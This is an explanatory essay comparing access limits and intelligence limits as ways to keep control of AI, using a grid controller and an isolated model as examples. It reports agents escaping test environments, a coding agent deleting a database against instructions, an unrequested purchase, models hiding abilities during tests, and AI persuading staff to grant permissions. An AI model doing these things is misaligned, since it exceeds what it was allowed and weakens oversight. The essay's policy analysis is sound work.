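The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 were clever enough to find a way out, and they had a network to escape into. Their developers could have prevented this by building less capable agents or by cutting the connection. Safety tests and laws have the same two options, and two imaginary systems show how much depends on the choice:

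- The grid controller is a modest model whose training took 10²² operations. It balances the electricity supply for 20 million people, and opens and closes switches without asking anyone.
- The isolated model took 10²⁷ operations to train and outperforms most experts in most fields. It runs on a computer with no network, where a few researchers type questions and read its answers.

### Limits on access

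In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, advise governments and companies to concentrate on three things they can decide for themselves:

- The deployment context is the job a system does together with the place where it does it. A model that transcribes old documents for an army has a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets.
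- Affordances are the system's "opportunities for affecting the world", such as an email account or the ability to run code.
- Permissions determine what the system may do with its affordances. For example, it might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts, not to publish them.

Affordances are roughly effectors, so affordances and permissions together amount to access. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there would do severe harm and could spread before people had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. In any context, they want operators to ask whether the system needs each affordance, consider everything that affordance would make possible, and limit permissions to what the task requires. They would reject a few uses regardless of the benefits, including direct control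 of nuclear weapons.

Some people prefer watching access to testing intelligence because researchers disagree about which abilities AI would need to escape control, and how much of each. Some researchers think it would have to be able to copy itself, but others don't. Companies also set different thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic had one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind had one for models that had substantially sped up AI development.

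An operator can list a system's permissions without settling how intelligent it is. The operator would also know which permissions they had granted, even if the model recognised a test and hid its abilities. The list could still be incomplete, because a system might gain access through a security flaw nobody knew about.

This advice works well for the grid controller. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions a day, 20 of which could black out a city. Spending a minute checking each action would take more than 33 hours a day. If the operator requires approval only for the 20 dangerous ones, the checks take 20 minutes. The advice helps less with the isolated model, which can act only through the people who read its answers. But if those people used it to design new AI, Stix and colleagues would consider the context high-stakes.

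### How much control have people lost?

Stix and colleagues also wanted a way to compare losses of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They converted the damage in dollars, d, into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀ d / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A loss of $550 trillion therefore scores 100. The scale has three degrees:

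- A deviation does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, which scores 62, and is fairly easy to contain. The figure is an inflation-adjusted threshold that the US government used in 2011 to identify national-level events.
- A bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios are in this group, and all of them end in human extinction.

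Knight Capital's loss of $460 million would score about 59, so the failure that ended the firm's independence would count only as a deviation. A national government might reasonably agree. But Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure for how severe an event is and for how hard it is to stop. Their scale therefore gives the same score to a brief, expensive disaster and a slow one that does the same damage because nobody can end it.

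The paper acknowledges that economic damage is an imperfect measure, and it leaves out human disempowerment because that is so uncertain. A country that gradually handed its government to AI might grow richer every year, and this scale would then show no harm even as its people lost their influence.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues don't expect limits on access to last, because AI keeps getting more capable and organisations gain money or military advantage by giving it more to do. They think society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced AI system has enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only needs something to set it off.

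Misalignment could do that, if the system's goals differed from what people intended. A pure malfunction, meaning any fault that doesn't involve misalignment, could do it too, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues describe older language models that, when asked about one very rare string of characters, explained the word "distribute" instead. The mistake was harmless in a chatbot, but an equally strange fault in the grid controller might not be.

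They compare the state of vulnerability to sitting on a powder keg. They argue that people should assume a loss of control will eventually happen unless the chance of a spark is zero. This is true if the risk stays constant. With a 1% chance each year, people would have about a 37% chance of getting through a century safely and almost no chance of getting through a millennium.

But the risk might fall. If it began at 10% a year and halved every year, there would be about an 81% chance that the disaster never happened, even though the yearly risk never reached zero. So the outcome depends on whether people improve safeguards faster than they connect more capable systems. Stix and colleagues recommend testing, monitoring and emergency plans to hold off the danger, which would be pointless if disaster were certain.

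### Limits on intelligence

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether it requires superhuman intelligence. Stix and colleagues found that some refer to AI more intelligent than humans and others to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

In October 2025, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes their conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. The prohibition would apply to a level of intelligence, but the first condition for lifting it is about safety and control.

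US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it faced long odds in Congress. The sponsors' summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

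The first definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a machine that only equalled people would count as superintelligent. The text of the introduced bill seems stricter. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count.

The second definition is closer to the rival view of the singularity. A system that excelled only at hacking and manipulation might meet it, but the crude nuclear trigger could not, because it can't plan. It is also unclear whether the isolated model, which isn't connected to anything, would have the capability to "execute" a plan. A court would have to decide whether a capability includes what a system could do if it were given access.

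The bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

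Reason objects that the sponsors themselves describe current models as able to hack and automate AI research, so their bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. This objection is hard to dismiss because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Such a broad ban goes well beyond prohibiting superintelligence, though people who want to stop at today's level may welcome it.

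### Counting operations

Legislators often use the amount of computing used to train a model as a proxy for its intelligence. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had staff and rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities great enough to pose a systemic risk.

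A developer can estimate this number before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line.

However, the number measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power for each answer. A newer model below the training threshold could therefore outperform an older one above it. The threshold also doesn't limit how many copies of a model its owner runs.

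### A combination of properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to restrict a combination of properties instead. He defines artificial general intelligence as the overlap of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess engine is intelligent without being general, and a chatbot may be general but need constant supervision. Aguirre thinks that AI with all three properties could replace people entirely, and that nobody could control it above human level.

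He proposes that governments track large-scale AI computing and cap the amount anyone could use to train or run AI. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Safety requirements would rise with the risk. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which could be extremely capable but would have to lack at least one of the properties.

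If inspectors could find all the computers, the cap on running AI would make it much harder for AI to win by numbers or speed, a danger that training thresholds and permissions mostly don't address. Karnofsky assumes that a human-level copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. On that assumption, a cap of 10¹⁸ (an invented figure) would allow at most 10,000 copies at human speed, or 100 copies at 100 times human speed.

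The liability rule has a weakness, because it would cover neither of the two imaginary systems. The grid controller isn't general, and the isolated model isn't autonomous. Aguirre's other measures might cover both. But a developer could give the isolated model autonomy, the third property, in an afternoon by running it in a loop.

### Rules about human control

Other rules refer directly to what people can no longer do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, doesn't mention intelligence when it defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

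Read literally, the Code's definition of loss of control includes some very small failures. Stix and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted an entire database after being told not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the Code is meant to cover such cases, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a "significant impact on the Union market".

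The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which AI operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If the grid controller ignored its operators for an hour until an engineer unplugged it, the operators would have lost control under the Code's wording but not under the report's.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires developers of frontier AI to report "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control that causes death or injury. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much longer definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote. It includes AI that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" and AI that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended.

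The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also covers both intelligence and access. According to CongressDocket, the bill counts threats to critical infrastructure as "adverse AI incidents". Congress.wiki says the bill's testing programme would help Congress assess whether AI might become superintelligent, and would develop options for preventing or managing this, including nationalisation.

On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. Countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and would commit to human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. This principle could apply to both imaginary systems, but nobody can tell whether it will until governments agree on a text.

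### Which rules apply to which system?

| Rule or proposal | Grid controller | Isolated model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's limits on access | Yes, as critical infrastructure | Mainly if it does AI research |
| October 2025 call for a prohibition | No | Only if it counts as superintelligent |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No, unless it has a precursor trait | Yes |
| EU AI Act, training threshold | No | Yes, if its developer puts it on the EU market |
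| EU AI Act, list of high-risk uses | Yes, if it serves as a safety component | No, unless someone gives it a listed use |
| EU Code of Practice, loss of control | No | Yes, if the AI Act's threshold applies to it |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, but it may never cause a reportable incident |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Yes |
| Aguirre's strict liability | No, it isn't general | No, it isn't autonomous |

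The Code, SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill define loss of control without requiring superhuman intelligence, but none would apply to the grid controller. SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Code's safety rules apply to models that pose a systemic risk under the AI Act. In practice, a rough measure of intelligence determines which systems are examined for loss of control under these rules.

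Only two rows clearly apply to the grid controller. One is Apollo Research's advice, which is voluntary. The other is a separate part of the AI Act that lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The Act lists systems by their purpose, so a small model can qualify. EU law therefore already combines the two approaches, but its list of uses is aimed at harm to health, safety and rights, not at the possibility that AI might come to decide human fate.

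### Where each approach fails

Limits on access may not contain a system intelligent enough to gain more access. Stix and colleagues concede that advanced AI might persuade people to grant it permissions or get around the limits in unforeseeable ways. An isolated model is safe only while everyone who could connect it decides not to. If its answers are valuable, those people will have a reason to connect it even if it never asks them to.

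A limit on intelligence fails in the opposite case. A country could obey a ban on superintelligence and still hand over its ministries, banks and police to thousands of ordinary AI systems, each well below any training threshold. The gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not break such a ban until AI reached the prohibited level, and by then people might already have lost much of their influence.

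Limits on access could also miss a handover if officials reviewed each system separately. Suppose a ministry gave each of its 50 AI systems only the permissions it needed. All 50 would pass the review, although together they might make nearly every decision. Stix and colleagues recommend checking how failures could spread between connected systems, which would help prevent accidents. To notice a handover, someone would also have to check which decisions the ministry could still make with all the systems switched off.

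### What would the limits cost?

A ban on more intelligent AI could prevent large benefits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical discoveries and lower costs for American families. Aguirre answers such objections by arguing that controllable tools could provide most of the same benefits. If he is right, a ban on his combination of properties would prevent far fewer benefits than a ban on every system that matches human performance. The loss would still be large if important discoveries turned out to need AI that could carry out long research projects by itself.

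Limits on access leave developers free to build better models, but they make those models less useful. A system that has to wait for approval is slower, and Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to gradually weaken the limits. Limits on access are also harder to enforce than limits on computing. Only a few companies make the specialised chips for large-scale AI, so Aguirre thinks governments could use that supply chain to verify computing limits. Enforcing limits on access depends on every hospital, bank and power company that uses AI, and on the staff who change the settings.

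Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that applies to both kinds of rule. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. Limits on access are the better choice for early action because an operator can restore a permission the same day it turns out to be safe, whereas a developer that cancels a year of training can't recover the lost time. But a limit on intelligence needs to be in place before anyone builds the system it is meant to prevent, because people might not be able to withdraw that system afterwards.

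The two approaches work best together, because tests of ability can show how far to trust limits on access. A power company can rely on an approval rule for its modest grid controller, which can't argue with the staff. If it replaced the controller with something like the isolated model, the same staff might face very persuasive requests for more permissions. The company would then need physical limits that the staff couldn't lift alone. If tests suggested that the model could get past those too, the only safeguard left would be not to build or connect it.
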